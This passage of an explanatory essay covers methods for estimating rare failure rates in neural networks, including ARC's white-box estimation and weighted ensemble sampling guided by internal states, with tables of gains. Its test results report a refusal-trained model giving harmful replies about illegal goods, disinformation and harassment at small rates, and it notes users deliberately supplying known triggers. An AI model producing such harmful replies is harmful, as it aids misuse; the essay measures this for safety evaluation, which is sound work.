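The calculation for a single artificial neuron shows why this can save work. Suppose the neuron computes 3x₁ − 4x₂ from two independent standard normal inputs and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. The variance before the cut-off is 9 + 16 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average to within about 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs.

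Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks higher-order terms, called cumulants, that measure how far the inputs depart from that curve. For wide networks, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons in a layer and K is the highest order tracked. If K is 3, doubling the width divides this error by eight.

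The table shows the measured gain for networks with 256 neurons per layer. A gain of 100 means sampling would need about 100 times as much arithmetic to be equally accurate.

| Hidden layers | Gain over random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. In the current software, minor operations take up most of the running time, so the saving in time is smaller.

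Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events by estimating how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Random sampling with the same computation would nearly always have found no values above the threshold. The method outperformed all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

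However, Wu and colleagues state that the method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation, before training. In a wide random network, the contributions of many neurons largely average out, which keeps the description simple. During training, neurons come to work together in the patterns that make the network useful.

The difficulty appears even in tiny trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks that each perform one simple task. ARC's researchers fully understand the smallest of the three they discuss in detail, but not the largest. One network in the collection finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 432 weights, while large language models have billions. According to *AlgZoo*, estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random sampling does would be "a major research breakthrough".

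ARC has since started a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest still uses random networks. AIcrowd, which runs it with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

The researchers are persisting because they conjecture that analyzing the underlying structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Jacob Hilton, who worked on both studies, presented this conjecture in the talk *Low probability estimation*. If it is true, someone could, for example, work out how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, and their results support it for wide, shallow, random networks, which may be the easiest case.

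### Prediction and explanation after the fact

Researchers who study a model's internal workings often start from a failure and look for its cause. The result can be useful, as failure analysis was for the Westinghouse amplifiers, but it is weak evidence that the method could have predicted the failure. A large model has so many internal features that some will match any failure by chance. Suppose a model gives five good replies and five bad ones, and a researcher checks 10,000 features that switch on and off at random. About ten of them will be on for every bad reply and off for every good one.

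To make a real prediction, a researcher would identify a mechanism, say which inputs will make the model fail and how often, and only then run them, along with similar inputs on which the mechanism should stay inactive. Few studies seem to do all of this for a large language model. Two studies from 2026 come close in different ways.

Wu and colleagues predicted the probabilities of rare events from networks' internal structure, without running any inputs, and checked each one against a very large random sample. But the networks were untrained and performed no task, so a "failure" was only a number crossing a threshold.

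The other study used a trained language model and real text, but relied on an internal signal rather than an identified mechanism. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal state early in a story to help predict whether the story would turn toxic. This worked far better than a control that repeated the procedure with random groups, so the internal state carried information about a failure that had not yet happened. Nobody has explained how that state leads to a toxic story, however, so the signal is more like a rising temperature that warns of a failing bearing than a model of how the bearing wears.

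### Directing the sampling with internal signals

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues borrowed from molecular simulation, combines such signals with counting. The model writes many replies at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups similar unfinished replies, copies some in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It then adjusts the replies' weights so each group keeps its share of the total probability.

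Suppose a model has started 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 95 look harmless and five look sinister. The method continues 50 stories from each group. The harmless ones now have a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019 each, and the sinister ones 0.05/50 = 0.001 each. If four of the sinister stories end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 4 × 0.001 = 0.4%. At that rate, 100 stories sampled in the ordinary way would include a toxic one less than half the time.

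Every word still comes from the original model, and a bad grouping of the stories makes the estimate less precise but still right on average. An error in a physical model of solder fatigue, by contrast, makes the predicted life wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. When the opening was about a girl who finds an old cabinet, about 1.24 stories in 100,000 turned toxic. Each run of the method used 14,336 stories. For the first three rows of the table, they grouped the stories by internal state at first and by a toxicity classifier's score later on. The gain is the number of ordinary samples needed to match the precision of one sample from the method.

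| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Estimate per 100,000 | Runs that found no toxic story | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, averaged over all tokens so far | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16× |
| Layer 3 and the final layer, latest token | 1.25 | 5.9% | 2.02× |
| Layer 3, latest token | 1.19 | 8.8% | 1.01× |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38× |
| At random | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18× |

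The toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely contain anything toxic. The internal state evidently held information that had not yet appeared in the text.

The best gain, a factor of 2.16, is modest. Estimating this probability to within about 20% would take about 930,000 stories with the best grouping, compared with two million by direct sampling. The gain is also uncertain. It was estimated from 40 runs, and even if the estimates followed a bell curve, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.2. It is also the best result from several settings on a single opening, and choosing the best result after the fact tends to exaggerate the gain. The reference rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so small differences between the estimates in the table mean little.

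The method was also tested on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. For one request about illegal goods, the estimated rate of harmful replies was 0.25% from direct sampling with 10,000 replies, an average of 0.31% from weighted ensemble sampling with 1,024 replies, and 0.57% from the method by Angell and colleagues. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as they appear to be for the stories, the gain over direct sampling was a factor of about 5 for this request. For two other requests, about disinformation and harassment, the same calculation gives factors of about 0.9 and 0.6, meaning the method did worse than direct sampling. Each request had only five runs, too few to establish any of these figures, and the harmful replies were common enough for direct sampling to find.

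Weighted ensemble sampling guided by internal states has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues estimated how often another story would exceed a strict threshold for toxicity, then reused the same samples for a looser one. The two rival methods, which had steered the model towards the original kind of failure, underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the guided sampling was within about 2%. Companies often revise their safety rules, so reusing samples in this way could save them from repeating their tests.

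### Whether mechanisms could give a failure rate

The most basic objection is that there is no agreed list of mechanisms. Even the hardware list became incomplete when lead-free solder arrived, and a list for language models would probably have larger gaps. ARC would reply that its kind of estimate needs only a precise definition of the bad output, not a list, because the calculation covers everything the network does. Wu and Hilton suggest that even a vague failure such as writing faulty code could be defined precisely by asking a second model whether the code contains bugs and recording the answer. But someone still has to think of each kind of failure to define it, and the second model can be wrong.

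A mechanism found in one model may also be absent from the next, because training starts again or changes the weights. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, discusses extending the work to a broader range of models and model families. Chip makers face a milder version of this problem when they refit Black's equation for a new metal. A method can still be useful on a new model even if the earlier findings don't hold there. Liu and colleagues chose a setting that had been fairly reliable on the small story model, the average state of the final layer, and applied it to Llama with some success. They could regroup the replies from scratch for each model because the method required no training. However, it does require access to internal states, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

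Finally, knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict the failure rate, which also depends on the operational profile. If a certain combination of requests makes a model fail 10% of the time and appears in one message in a million, it causes one failure per 10 million messages on average.

At that rate, replaying 200,000 random conversations would almost certainly reveal no failure. But the operational profile would be much more useful if the developer could recognise the trigger. It could then search a billion past messages, find about 1,000 that contain the trigger, and replay only those with the new model. This would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. The estimate would hold only while users behaved as before, because people who want the failure will supply the trigger on purpose once they learn it.
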